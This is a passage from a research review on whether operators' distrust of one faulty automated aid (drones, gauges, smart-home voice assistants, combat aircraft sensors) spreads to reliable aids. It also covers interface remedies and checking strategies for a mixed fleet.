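| Gauge tasks, 2009 to 2013, including Keller and Rice and Tunstall and colleagues | Mostly students | One short session | 2, 4 or 8 gauges, 1 faulty | 15 to 30 points | Extra steering task with two gauges | Some groups had accuracy figures and feedback | Mostly agreement | Loss |
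| Shaw | 161 students | One session | 4 drones, 1 faulty | 30 points | Low | Half the groups had accuracy figures and feedback | Ratings, checking, accuracy | Partial loss |
| Lopez and colleagues | 82 students | About an hour | 4 rooms, 1 faulty | 40 points | Low, manual control allowed | Yes | Ratings, use | Gain with one voice, no loss of trust with four |
| Lyons and colleagues, 2024 | 13 fighter pilots | Six scenarios | 4 aircraft, 1 faulty | Errors in four scenarios against none | Several duties in a cockpit | Yes | Ratings, choice of aircraft | No significant loss |
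| Jackson, 2026 | – | – | 2 drones, 1 faulty | 10 or 40 points | Several tasks at once | – | Ratings, use | Loss beside the worse drone |
| Oxygen-mask surveys by Winter and colleagues and Mehta and Rice | 98 and 392 members of the public | None | Several devices, 1 faulty | Imagined failure | None | Yes | Ratings | Loss |

Some of the disagreement may come from sample size, since a small study can easily miss a partial loss of trust. Apart from the smart home study, the studies that found no loss had only 18, 6 and 13 participants, and most of the studies that found a loss were larger.

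### Experience and exposure

Lopez and colleagues count only three studies of trust strategies that ran over several days: two by Lee and Moray and one by Lewandowsky and colleagues. All three are among the few they count as evidence for component-specific trust. Muir and Moray's operators also had long training. Most other studies used undergraduates who had barely used the system, so novices may judge the aids together and learn to separate them later, because a long record of correct answers should protect an aid from suspicion when another aid fails.

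The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Lewandowsky's study had only one pump, so it did not test whether distrust spreads. The others all used the simulated milk plant, where exposure was long and the components were also easy to tell apart.

"Experience" also covers both practice with a particular system and knowledge of the field. The students in the milk plant knew nothing about running a dairy but had practised on that particular plant. The fighter pilots knew a great deal about combat flying but encountered the simulated aircraft in only six scenarios. If both groups did keep their trust in each aid separate, either kind of experience might be enough to produce that result, or the cause might be something else.

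Some results do not fit at all. The smart-home students spent at most an hour on the experiment, yet those who heard four voices lost trust only in the faulty room. Conversely, Lopez and colleagues list a 2019 drone study by Foroughi and colleagues among those that found a pull-down, although it recruited military cadets, who may have had some familiarity with such a system. Cadets are not experienced drone operators, but they are closer to being so than psychology students are.

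Lopez and colleagues say that the effect of exposure on trust strategy has not been tested. A direct test would require following the same people for weeks and repeatedly measuring how much a fault in one aid lowers their trust in the others.

### Workload and freedom of choice

Lopez and Pak offered a different explanation in their 2020 review, *Does One Bad Machine Spoil the Bunch?*, and the smart-home paper develops it. They noticed that studies supporting system-wide trust tend to give people little "decisional freedom", meaning flexibility in how they use the automation. These studies impose time limits, a difficult main task or a second task. A busy operator may feel that they can only keep up by relying on the automation completely, which leaves no room to treat one aid differently from another. An operator who has time and could do the job by hand can judge each aid separately, though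 they may still judge them together.

The smart home experiment fits this account. Students worked at their own pace, with no penalty for mistakes, and rated their confidence in doing the task unaided at over 90 out of 100. At first they automated any given room in only about a third of the trials, and later they cut back only on the faulty room. The milk plant experiment fits too, because its operators could always run the pump themselves.

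High workload could explain why people fail to single out the faulty aid, but it is less clear why it would make them use the good aids less. An operator who is forced to rely on every aid should keep using the good ones.

People usually depend on automation more as their tasks get harder, but studies disagree about whether they also trust it more. In a review of research on trust and dependence, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) found only three usable studies that had varied workload and measured both. Trust rose with workload in one, fell in another and did not change in the third. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reported evidence that mental load affects some of the ways people update their trust in an AI but not others. If so, workload may be too broad a factor to predict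 much.

Several experiments in the table also count against the explanation. Distrust spread in the four-gauge task without any steering, and it seems to have spread among Shaw's informed students, who had little else to do and could always look at the photograph. It also spread in the oxygen-mask surveys, where there was no task and negative feelings were the better predictor. The surveys are weak evidence because participants had no record of the other devices to judge them by. The fighter pilots are a better counterexample. They were busy and, as far as the published account shows, had no way to make the strike themselves, yet they showed no significant pull-down.

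### Knowing which aid erred

People can confine their distrust to the faulty aid only if they know which one it is. In the pilot study, the researchers told pilots about any error they had overlooked. In the smart home, the voice assistant reported each failure and named the living room, whether the student heard one voice or four. Neither study found that distrust spread to the other aids. In the milk plant, operators could check the valve themselves.

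Shaw's informed students provide the main evidence that knowing which aid is faulty isn't enough to stop distrust from spreading. They knew which drone to doubt but, according to Walliser and colleagues, still trusted the reliable ones too little. Participants in the four-gauge task who had accurate information also showed the effect.

Knowing an aid's accuracy may affect trust differently from being told each time which aid made an error. A student who knows that the first drone is 70% accurate has reason to be careful with it, but still has to connect that figure with each wrong label as it appears. An announcement that identifies the drone after each error removes that step. No study in the table compares accuracy figures with such announcements.

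Even a perfect announcement identifies only the faulty aircraft, not the cause, so a pilot could still suspect that other aircraft share the fault. If identifying the faulty aircraft stops distrust from spreading, this could be because people understand the situation better or because they stop thinking about shared faults.

### What the researchers measured

Trust ratings and actual use are much less closely related than the literature often assumes. Patton averaged the published correlations between them, weighted by sample size, and got 0.15, so differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in use between people. The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Lee and Moray's 1992 plant study contributed three, all slightly negative, and Muir and Moray's study of six operators contributed both −0.16 and the 0.71.

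*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) shows the same gap within one experiment. The study tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, they monitored a system, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources, all at once. Automation was available for each task, and the aviators could switch it on unprompted or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

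Ranes and colleagues measured trust in two ways. A questionnaire before the trials asked about each aviator's general tendency to trust automation (often called trait trust), and a checklist after each trial asked how much they trusted that particular system. The published results are regressions rather than simple correlations, but they imply a correlation of about 0.49 between the two measures (*p* = 0.047). Neither measure predicted what the aviators did (see the *p*-values in the next table).

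| Measure of trust | Switching automation on unprompted | Accepting a prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General tendency to trust | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Trust in this system | 0.99 | 0.39 |

The two measures also did not predict how long the automation stayed on. The choice to automate depended far more on the task. Aviators chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not.

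A study of 17 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation across people only if the correlation is about 0.63 or higher. Detecting Patton's average correlation of 0.15 would take about 350 people. The aviators' results are therefore as consistent with a weak link between trust and behaviour as with no link.

The study cannot show whether distrust spreads between aids, because reliability changed between trials, not between aids. It does help in interpreting null results, because the aviators used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. If a 20-point change in an aid's own reliability made no detectable difference to its use, the much smaller effect of another aid's fault would be very hard to see in behaviour. Five minutes may have been too short for the aviators to notice the difference, or, as Ranes and colleagues suggest, 70% may have seemed good enough.

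Trust ratings and behaviour could change together in an experiment on spreading distrust even when they correlate weakly across people. For example, everyone could rate the reliable drones a little lower and check them a little more, even if the most trusting people were not the ones who checked least. Experiments that changed an aid's reliability provide more relevant evidence. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed these experiments in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

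If a neighbour's fault works in the same way, the pull-down should be easier to find in ratings than in behaviour. But it appeared mainly in behaviour in the gauge tasks, and ratings did not fall significantly in the milk plant and fighter pilot studies. The choice of measure therefore does not explain why the two groups of studies disagree and, if anything, makes the disagreement harder to explain.

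Patton lists Rice and Geels's four-gauge paper among those that treat dependence as a measure of trust, so lower agreement with the perfect aids in that experiment need not mean lower trust.

Other studies measure intentions. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises an earlier study of a "one bad apple" effect, in which people used several algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed badly, they became less willing to use the others, even unrelated ones. These people had used the algorithms, whereas the airline passengers had only imagined a flight. But what people say they are willing to do still differs from what they do under a deadline.

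### Too many differences at once

Shaw's students and the fighter pilots make the most natural comparison, since both supervised four uncrewed aircraft, one of them faulty. One study points to a partial pull-down and the other found no significant one. Between them, the following changed:

- the operators, from students to experienced pilots
- the setting, from a desktop program to an immersive cockpit
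- the sample, from 161 people to 13
- the help with errors, from feedback in half the groups to an announcement of any error the pilot had missed
- the workload, from accepting or checking labels to several duties at once.

Any of these five differences could explain the different results. The four other than sample size have two settings each, which makes 16 possible combinations. The two studies cover only three of them, even if Shaw's informed and uninformed groups are counted separately. Dolan's press account attributes the pilots' result to expertise, which is only one of the five differences.

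Operators may also differ from one another in ways that the task doesn't explain. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust between AI agents by how often they paid to check a teammate's work. After a single failure, some models went back to checking only the teammate that had failed, while others became more cautious towards the whole team. The result shows that both strategies can occur under the same conditions, though it isn't evidence about people.

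If people are similarly mixed, an average would hide it. In the averaging formula, *w* = 0.5 could mean either that everyone judges the aids half separately and half together, or that half the operators keep the aids entirely separate and the other half do not distinguish between them at all. The two groups would need different help, and studies that recruited them in different proportions would get different results.

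### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Novices and experts would have to do the same task, with workload and error labelling varied independently. Shaw's four-drone task would work well. Half of the novices and half of the experts would also do a second task to keep them busy. In each of the four resulting groups, half of the people would see a message naming the drone after every wrong label, and the rest would see no message. Everyone could open the photograph and overrule the software.

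All four drones would label every target correctly in the first half of the session. In the second half, one drone's accuracy would drop to 70% for some operators, while a control group would continue with four perfect drones. The smart-home study had no such control group. The main comparison would be between the two groups' trust in the three drones that stay accurate for both.

| If the main cause is | The pull-down should shrink |
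| --- | --- |
| Lack of experience | Among experts, whether or not they are busy or see the messages |
| High workload | Without the second task, among novices and experts alike |
| Not knowing which aid erred | When a message names the drone |
| The choice of measure | In ratings or in checking, but not in both |

More than one of these could turn out to be true. Messages might help only operators who have time to read them, for example.

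Two additions would take little extra work. Asking operators at the end which drone was faulty would distinguish those who never knew from those who knew and still doubted the other drones. Adding a third group, of students trained on the simulator over several sessions, would separate the effect of familiarity with the system from that of professional expertise.

The main obstacle is the number of people needed. If the pull-down differs between novices and experts by half a standard deviation, then by a rough calculation a study needs about 500 operators, half of them experts, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That total includes the control groups but not the trained students. The same 500 would be enough to test workload and labelling, because each of those also splits the sample in half. Testing whether messages help only when workload is low would take about four times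 as many.

The experiment would need fewer people if every operator supervised both a faulty fleet and a perfect one, in random order. About 130 people, 65 of them experts, would be enough if the difference is half a standard deviation of each person's change in trust. However, distrust from a faulty first fleet could linger into the second, which would make the perfect fleet a poor baseline. Comparing only the operators' first fleets would avoid this, but would lose most of the reduction in participants.

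## Whether interface design can keep trust specific

If distrust spreads because operators lose track of which aid erred, a better display should stop it. But separating the aids on a screen may do little if distrust spreads because operators regard them as one system. Researchers have tried making the aids look or sound different and telling the operator how accurate each one is.

An operator can remember a red drone more easily than one of four grey ones, but can't judge its accuracy from its colour. An accuracy figure provides that information, as long as the operator can match it to the right drone.

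Suppose each of Shaw's four drones labels ten targets, and an operator notices all three of the first drone's errors. For half of those errors, the operator forgets which drone was responsible and picks one of the four at random. On average, the operator will attribute 1.875 errors to the first drone and 0.375 to each of the others, so the drones will seem to be 81.25% and 96.25% accurate. The averaging formula gives the same values for *w* = 0.5. In this example, forgetting the source of any share of the errors has the same effect as averaging with *w* equal to that share.

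Poor memory alone could therefore cause distrust to spread partially, even in someone who doesn't tend to group the drones. Distinctive colours should reduce this spread, and a visible record of each drone's accuracy should remove it. Any spread that remained would need another explanation, such as the user suspecting a shared fault or not believing the figures.

### Making the aids look different

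Gestalt psychology, which studies how people perceive separate items as wholes, gives some reason to expect that appearance matters. People tend to see items as a group when they are close together, look alike or move together. Bean, Rice and Keller (2011), in *The effect of Gestalt psychology on the system-wide trust strategy in automation*, applied these ideas to the flight simulation mentioned earlier. According to Lopez and colleagues, system-wide trust in that simulation worsened performance even with the reliable subsystems. This shows that mentally grouping aids can do harm, but not that a different visual arrangement would prevent it.

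Kluck, Kohn and colleagues (2018), from the same research team as Shaw, tested appearance more directly in *Stereotypical of Us to Stereotype Them*. As Lopez and colleagues describe the experiment, participants identified targets with the help of four drones. For half the participants the drones looked similar, and for the other half they differed in colour, wing shape and size. Compliance and trust ratings indicated system-wide trust in both groups.

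Lopez and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the differences but still thought of each drone as just another drone. That seems plausible, because all four did the same job. Participants could also reasonably have ignored the differences if they were worried about a shared fault, since they couldn't tell anything about a drone's recognition software from its paint and wings.

Appearance could have had an effect even if both groups showed system-wide trust. Under Lopez and colleagues' strict definition, trust would still count as system-wide if a design halved the spread of distrust. The next table shows such a case for Shaw's fleet, with invented values of *w*.

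| Drones | Weight *w* | Trust in the faulty drone | Trust in each sound drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look alike | 0.6 | 83.5 | 95.5 |
| Look different | 0.3 | 76.75 | 97.75 |

Both rows show system-wide trust, but the second operator would be much better at deciding which drone to check. Comparing the size of the pull-down in the two groups is more useful than a separate verdict on each, which does not show how much they differ.

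Other attempts to mark the aids as different have not worked well either. Names and supposed capabilities had no detectable effect on the fighter pilots, and Ross's participants rated two robots more similarly when they believed the robots were of different types.

*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) examined two easily distinguished partners, a human expert and an AI that supported the expert. Among the 219 participants who judged this pairing, an error by the expert lowered all three measures of trust in the expert but had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the team. The researchers did not test whether trust in the expert fell more than trust in the AI, so the result is only suggestive. It also conflicts with the survey by Mehta and colleagues, in which a pilot's error sharply reduced trust in the aircraft's devices,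 so even the difference between a person and a machine does not always keep distrust from spreading.

### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues thought appearance might be too superficial and tried voices instead. Earlier work by Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994) had found that people distinguish between voices even when they come from the same device. Lopez and colleagues call their approach "humanness design", meaning features intended to help a system connect and communicate with its user.

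In the smart-home experiment described earlier, students set each room's lights with a slider or handed the job to a voice assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had four, each responsible for one room and with its own name and computer-generated female voice. The assistants reported successes and failures in neutral wording, because an apology might have repaired some of the lost trust.

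The students rated their trust in each room after 12 fault-free trials and again after 48 trials with the faulty living room. The table gives average trust on the 100-point scale and the share of trials in which students used the automation, before and after the fault appeared.

| Room | Trust, one voice | Trust, four voices | Use, one voice | Use, four voices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Living room (faulty) | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 | 35% → 28% | 35% → 22% |
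| Bedroom | 45 → 68 | 46 → 42 | 35% → 51% | 38% → 35% |
| Kitchen | 46 → 65 | 45 → 43 | 34% → 52% | 36% → 35% |
| Dining room | 46 → 63 | 44 → 41 | 34% → 50% | 35% → 34% |

The number of voices affected how trust changed across the rooms (*F*(3, 78) = 5.41, *p* = 0.002). With four voices, only trust in the living room changed significantly, so Lopez and colleagues concluded that using four voices may have promoted component-specific trust.

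However, the one-voice students showed the contrast effect described earlier, so there was no pull-down for the four voices to prevent. This experiment alone gives designers no reason to add voices to keep operators from abandoning good components.

The single voice had an important advantage because students' trust separated good automation from bad more sharply. At the end, students with one voice trusted the reliable rooms about 44 points more than the faulty one. With four voices, the gap was about 18 points, and students gave three rooms that had never failed an average rating of only 42. The four-voice group's trust was still more specific by Lopez and colleagues' definition.

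The number of trials gives some support to Lopez and colleagues' alternative explanation, that the one-voice students were simply becoming better calibrated. Students used each room's automation in about a third of the first 12 trials, so their first ratings rested on only about four results per room. By the second rating, the one-voice students had seen each sound room's automation succeed about 24 more times, so a rise in their trust is unsurprising.

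Lopez and colleagues prefer their original reading because trust in the sound rooms changed while those rooms' reliability stayed the same. But trust also changes this way while people are still learning how reliable something is. The other group's behaviour is harder to explain with the calibration account, because students with four voices saw about 17 more successes in each sound room and their trust did not rise at all.

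Perhaps the students built up trust in each of the four assistants separately, whereas successes in every room added to their trust in a single assistant. Alternatively, the students may have learned that the other rooms were reliable, but the living-room failures made them warier of all the assistants. These two effects could cancel out and leave the ratings flat, in which case distrust would have spread without showing in the averages. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparison groups whose living room never became faulty, which the study lacked.

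Human-likeness does not explain the pattern by itself either. Lopez and colleagues suggest that it might account for the rise in trust, since earlier studies with less human-like aids found a fall. But both of their groups heard human-like voices, and trust in the sound rooms rose in only one group. The two versions also differed in the number of names and the screen layout, so the voices may not have caused the difference.

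The effect on use is less settled than the published conclusion suggests. The number of voices did not significantly change the pattern of use (*F*(3, 78) = 1.26, *p* = 0.295), and Lopez and colleagues inferred that their design influenced perceptions more than behaviour. Yet use of the sound rooms rose by 16 to 18 percentage points with one voice and hardly changed with four, much as trust did. The reported test assesses whether the voices changed the differences between rooms over time, so it is poor at detecting a change that affects most rooms alike, as this one did.

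Use was also a weak indicator of trust in this task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* describes a standard model in which people are more likely to delegate when they trust the automation more than they trust themselves. The students' average self-confidence was above 90, and their average trust in a room never exceeded 68. By that model, a student with those ratings should have adjusted nearly every light by hand, so many students must have used the assistants for other reasons, such as convenience or curiosity. A display could therefore change trust considerably in this kind of setting without changing what people do.

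### Showing each aid's record

Unlike its appearance, an aid's performance record indicates how much it deserves to be trusted. Shaw cites a 2007 study by Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce in which feedback on performance reduced poor decisions about when to use automation. Results with several aids have been less encouraging. Winter and colleagues report that distrust still spread across the aids among informed participants in the four-gauge task, and the same happened in the drone experiment.

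These results suggest that forgetting which aid erred is not the whole explanation. It may still contribute, because Shaw's informed students had to remember which figure belonged to which drone while the targets arrived. Keeping each figure always visible beside its drone would be a stronger remedy, but this experiment did not test that.

People can also know that an adviser is poor and follow it anyway. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received no feedback did not adjust their reliance on an AI assistant to its quality, although their ratings were somewhat sensitive to it, with unhelpful assistants rated as less persuasive and more deceptive. Participants' estimates of how often an assistant erred matched its helpfulness only when feedback confirmed the errors. In another experiment, participants' estimates of how often human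 advisers erred were related to the advisers' records, but their reliance was not.

This research concerns how people respond to an adviser's own quality, so it does not show whether feedback limits the spread of distrust from one adviser to others. It suggests that a display should be tested on what operators do with it, because an operator who can correctly state every drone's accuracy may still check the wrong photographs.

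Modern AI systems can also state their confidence in each answer, which would be easier to display than a record that someone has to compile. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that these statements are often poorly calibrated and may mislead users. It leaves open whether reliability estimates based on an agent's measured behaviour would produce better-calibrated trust.

Confidence scores and records also give the operator different information. If a drone that is right 70% of the time produces ten labels, its record is a reason to be careful with all ten. Well-calibrated confidence scores could show which three are most likely to be wrong. But if the drone attaches high confidence to every label, its scores will make it look as dependable as its more reliable neighbours.

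A live record can also mislead, because short records are noisy. Suppose a display shows how many of each drone's last ten checked labels were right. A drone that is 70% accurate has about a 3% chance of showing a perfect score. But if three drones are each 98% accurate, there is a 45% chance that at least one will show an error, and an operator who took the scores literally would distinguish between equally good drones. Showing the number of checks beside the percentage would make it clearer how little evidence a short record provides.

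Separate records can also encourage operators to judge each aid too separately. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant whose subsystems work independently but must all function for the plant to operate safely. The designer of such a plant may want an operator to stop using every subsystem when one becomes unreliable. For drones that run the same software, a display could show the software's combined record alongside each drone's own, so that the operator can see evidence of both shared faults and faults in a single drone.

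Recent experiments with several AI advisers may not measure trust in a way that shows whether an interface can keep it specific to each AI. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people completed 50 prediction tasks and could change their predictions after seeing advice from a panel of AIs. The study defined reliance as following the panel's majority. By that measure, someone who distrusted one AI but agreed with the majority for other reasons would look the same as someone who trusted all of them. To test a display of each AI's record, researchers would need to measure how much weight a person gives each AI when the AIs disagree.

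### What each remedy changed

The remedies seem to work better for some outcomes than for others. In the next table, a dash means that published accounts give no clear result for that outcome.

| Remedy | Ratings | Behaviour | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different colours, wings and sizes (Kluck and colleagues) | Spread remained | Spread remained in compliance | – |
| Aircraft names and supposed capabilities (Lyons and colleagues) | No detectable effect | – | – |
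| Four voices instead of one (Lopez and colleagues) | Only the faulty room lost trust, but the sound rooms no longer gained it | No significant effect on the pattern of use | – |
| Accuracy information in the four-gauge task (Rice and Geels) | – | Spread remained in agreement with the aids | Better overall |
| Accuracy figures and feedback for drones (Shaw, Walliser and colleagues) | Faulty drone rated lower, sound drones still undertrusted | – | Slightly better |

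The evidence is stronger for providing information about accuracy than for changing appearance. Accuracy information helped people distinguish between the drones in their ratings and somewhat improved performance in both tasks. The experiments may have missed modest benefits from changing appearance. Voices had the largest effect on ratings, but not the effect a designer would want.

However, performance can improve without trust becoming more specific. A gauge operator who learns that three aids are perfect can score better by agreeing with them more often, even if the faulty fourth aid still makes the operator a little too wary of the other three. That may be good enough for someone running a real system, but a researcher needs more than a better score to determine whether people judge aids separately.

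None of these experiments compared appearance and records in the same task, yet the two may work best together. A distinctive colour could help an operator connect an accuracy figure with the right drone, even if the colour has no effect on its own. Testing this would require four groups: one with neither remedy, one with only distinctive colours, one with only accuracy records, and one with both.

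A single display may also not suit everyone. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises an exploratory study in which Chung and Yang examined how people rated one agent when another was present. Some participants pulled their ratings of the agents together, fewer pushed them apart, and others showed no bias.

A display that emphasises the differences between aids could help people who blur them but mislead people who already exaggerate them. Chung and Yang recommend tailoring remedies to the individual, which would require measuring each operator's bias before choosing a display. A short practice session with aids of known reliability might be enough to measure it, but only if each person's bias stays the same from one session to the next.

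## Supervising a fleet whose sensors differ in reliability

A display helps a supervisor only if it changes which images they open, and every image takes time to check. In a hypothetical example, four drones send 100 labelled images each. Three are right 98% of the time and the fourth is right 70% of the time. Checking an image takes five seconds and always reveals a wrong label.

| Images checked | Time (seconds) | Errors caught | Errors left |
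| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 25 from each drone | 500 | 9 | 27 |
| All 100 from the weak drone | 500 | 30 | 6 |
| All 400 | 2,000 | 36 | 0 |

Checking the weak drone takes about 17 seconds for each error caught. Checking the other three takes another 1,500 seconds and catches only six more errors, at 250 seconds each. That may be worth the time if a wrong label could lead to a strike on a friendly truck, but probably not if the drones are counting parked cars.

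Constant checking can also leave too little time for decisions. In the survival game in *Trust Between AI Agents*, one AI model never learned to check a reliable teammate less often. It did worst in every scenario with failures, and 99% of its deaths came from a penalty for indecision. The game punished delay heavily and its players were AI models, but a human pilot who spends half an hour checking labels may also run out of time to act on them.

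### What each position implies for the checks

A supervisor with fully system-wide trust has no reason to check one drone's images more than another's, so 500 seconds of checking catches about 9 errors. With component-specific trust, the supervisor uses all 100 checks on the weak drone and catches 30 errors.

Most of the experiments that found a spread of distrust suggest that it spreads only partly. With *w* = 0.5 in the averaging formula, the supervisor would treat the weak drone as 80.5% accurate and each of the others as 94.5% accurate. The effect on errors caught depends on how the supervisor turns trust into checks. A supervisor who always starts with the drone they doubt most would still use all 100 checks on the weak one and catch just as many errors. One who divides the checks in proportion to their doubts would give the weak drone about 54 and catch 17 errors. A simple rule, such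 as "finish the worst drone's images first", might therefore prevent most of the loss without changing anyone's trust. No experiment covered here has tested such a rule.

If the drones might share a fault, the supervisor should keep a few checks for the other three. Checking ten images from each would take 150 seconds. A drone that had also dropped to 70% accuracy would show at least two errors in ten images 85% of the time, while a drone that was still 98% accurate would do so less than 2% of the time. The remaining 350 seconds would cover 70 of the weak drone's images, so if the other drones were sound, the supervisor would catch about 22 errors instead of 30. These checks are easier to justify early in a mission, before the other drones have built up a record.

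All these figures rest on the optimistic assumption that checks are quick and perfect. Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, had 40 military aircrew fly a low-level route in virtual reality while judging target proposals from simulated drones. Each proposal came with a statement about where the target lay relative to a reference point, and half of these statements were false. At first the aircrew took nearly eight seconds per proposal and got about half of them wrong, no better than guessing. Some of them then trained for 45 minutes on 160 practice proposals, with feedback on each. A day later, the trained group got 25% wrong and took 6.0 seconds per proposal, compared with 43% and 7.1 seconds for the untrained group.

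Suppose the supervisor in the example is also wrong 25% of the time and always replaces the drone's label with their own. Checking the weak drone's images would reduce its errors from 30 to 25 and take 600 seconds. Checking a sound drone's images would increase its errors from 2 to 25. Checking all 400 images would leave 100 errors, nearly three times as many as checking none. Recognising a truck may be much easier than this spatial task, so these exact figures don't apply to it. But a supervisor who is less accurate than a drone should overrule it only when the photograph leaves little doubt.

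### Where people look

Without guidance, people do not seem to give the least reliable sensor the most attention. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) tracked the eyes of 96 participants who each monitored three automated displays, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, under both low and high workload. Participants spread their attention about equally across the displays throughout the experiment. They detected a similar share of the failures on each display, and fewer failures when workload was high.

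If the displays made equally many decisions, the 70% reliable display produced 60% of the errors and the 95% reliable display only 10%, yet participants gave each about a third of their attention. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people monitor several displays with system-wide trust by default. The eye tracking fits that conclusion but does not establish it, because people may look at a display they trust to follow the task. Every participant also had the same mix of displays, so the experiment could not show whether the least reliable display lowered trust in the others. The cause may matter less to someone organising a control room than the fact that participants did not shift their attention to the least reliable display unprompted.

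Participants overlooked misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. If all 30 of the weak drone's errors are missed targets, a supervisor who opens only the images with a reported target will catch none of them. Supervisors therefore need to check the images that a miss-prone sensor labels as empty.

Watching for errors works even less well when they are rare. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Devlin, Pak and colleagues, 2023), 73 people monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes while the automation made one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% identified the miss, and 67% identified the false alarm. A supervisor who only watches the three reliable drones may well overlook most of their six errors. A fixed number of deliberate checks would at least not depend on the supervisor noticing something wrong.

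### Pilots directing uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force plans to put fighter pilots in this position. It has ordered two designs of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside a crewed fighter and take direction from its pilot. Stassis (2026) reported in October, in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, that a pilot had already directed one from the cockpit. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, notes that past proposals ranged from three to eight drones per fighter. If the pilot checked each drone for five seconds every minute, three drones would take 15 seconds of each minute and eight would take 40.

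Scielzo and Lin (2025) studied a similar task in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*. Their 28 participants, half of them military pilots, flew an F-16 simulator and directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences, some of which were decoys. A cockpit tablet combined the aircraft's sensor data into one confidence score for each possible target. Participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to strike. They could also open each aircraft's own data, and after each decision they saw a message showing whether it was correct.

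Trust averaged 3.8 out of 5 in missions where the recommendations were good throughout or at first, and 2.4 where they were bad throughout or at first. When the recommendations' accuracy changed partway through a mission, trust did not change significantly. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust for the rest of the mission, though not for the next one. In a fleet, an operator could therefore keep trusting a sensor that starts well and then deteriorates.

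The evidence for anchoring is only suggestive. In the missions with mixed accuracy, the results section describes three recommendations of one kind followed by two of the other, so the early recommendations were also the majority. But the paper's table of missions gives different schedules for two of the four. Scielzo and Lin also measured trust in the system as a whole, so the study cannot show whether pilots would have singled out one bad aircraft.

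Giving pilots more information does not always help. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 US Army aviators handle several tasks at once with automation that could take over some of them. In half of the sessions, the display showed what the automation was doing and why. This raised the aviators' workload, made them worse at monitoring the system, and did not significantly increase their trust, but letting them choose when to hand over a task improved trust. Vogl and colleagues recommend a simple display by default, with the detail available on demand or in selected phases of flight.

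For a mixed fleet, that suggests showing one accuracy figure beside each vehicle, with the full record a tap away. This is an inference, because the displays explained the automation's current behaviour and did not compare the records of several vehicles. It fits Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey's warning in December 2026, reported by Trevithick, that connecting everything risks "drowning people in the data".

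### A weak sensor behind good neighbours

Averaging also makes the supervisor trust the weak drone too much, as Ross's participants seemed to do with the poorer aid. With *w* = 0.5, a supervisor who checks only drones they believe are less than 80% accurate would accept all 100 of the weak drone's labels, including the 30 wrong ones.

Software can hide a weak sensor in the same way. Suppose a tablet like Scielzo and Lin's averaged the confidence of four aircraft, and three good sensors each gave a possible target 75% while a faulty one gave it 99%. The average would be 81%, just over the threshold for a strike, although none of the good sensors would have recommended one alone. Scielzo and Lin do not describe their formula, so their tablet may not work this way. A designer could reduce the risk by giving less weight to sensors with poor records and flagging any recommendation that depends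 on a single aircraft.

Fleet-wide targets have the same weakness. The four drones in the example are right 91% of the time on average, so they would meet a fleet-wide requirement of 90% even though one of them is wrong 30% of the time. A separate requirement for each vehicle would identify that drone.

### Choices for a mixed fleet

The next table applies the main options to the example. Its last column describes tests in which the aids differed in reliability.

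| Choice | Effect in the example | Test with unequal aids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show each vehicle's record | Could direct 100 checks to the weak drone, which catches 30 errors | Performance improved, but some distrust still spread |
| Name the vehicle that erred | Helps the supervisor find the weak drone during the mission | Used in the pilot and smart-home studies, but not compared with leaving it out |
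| Remove the weakest drone | 6 errors in 300 labels without any checks | None |
| Repair it to 98% | 8 errors in 400 labels without any checks | None |
| Give weak drones to one supervisor | Helps only if checking time moves with them | None |
| Train on mixed reliability | Could teach supervisors to check the weak drone first | None |

Records have the best support, and separating them by condition could make them more useful. Suppose the weak drone takes half of its 100 images by day, when it is 95% accurate, and half at dusk, when it is 45% accurate. Its overall accuracy is still 70%, but 27.5 of its 30 expected errors come at dusk. Checking only the 50 dusk images would take 250 seconds and catch more than 90% of the errors. However, records this detailed need many more checked images, and a new drone would have very few in most categories.

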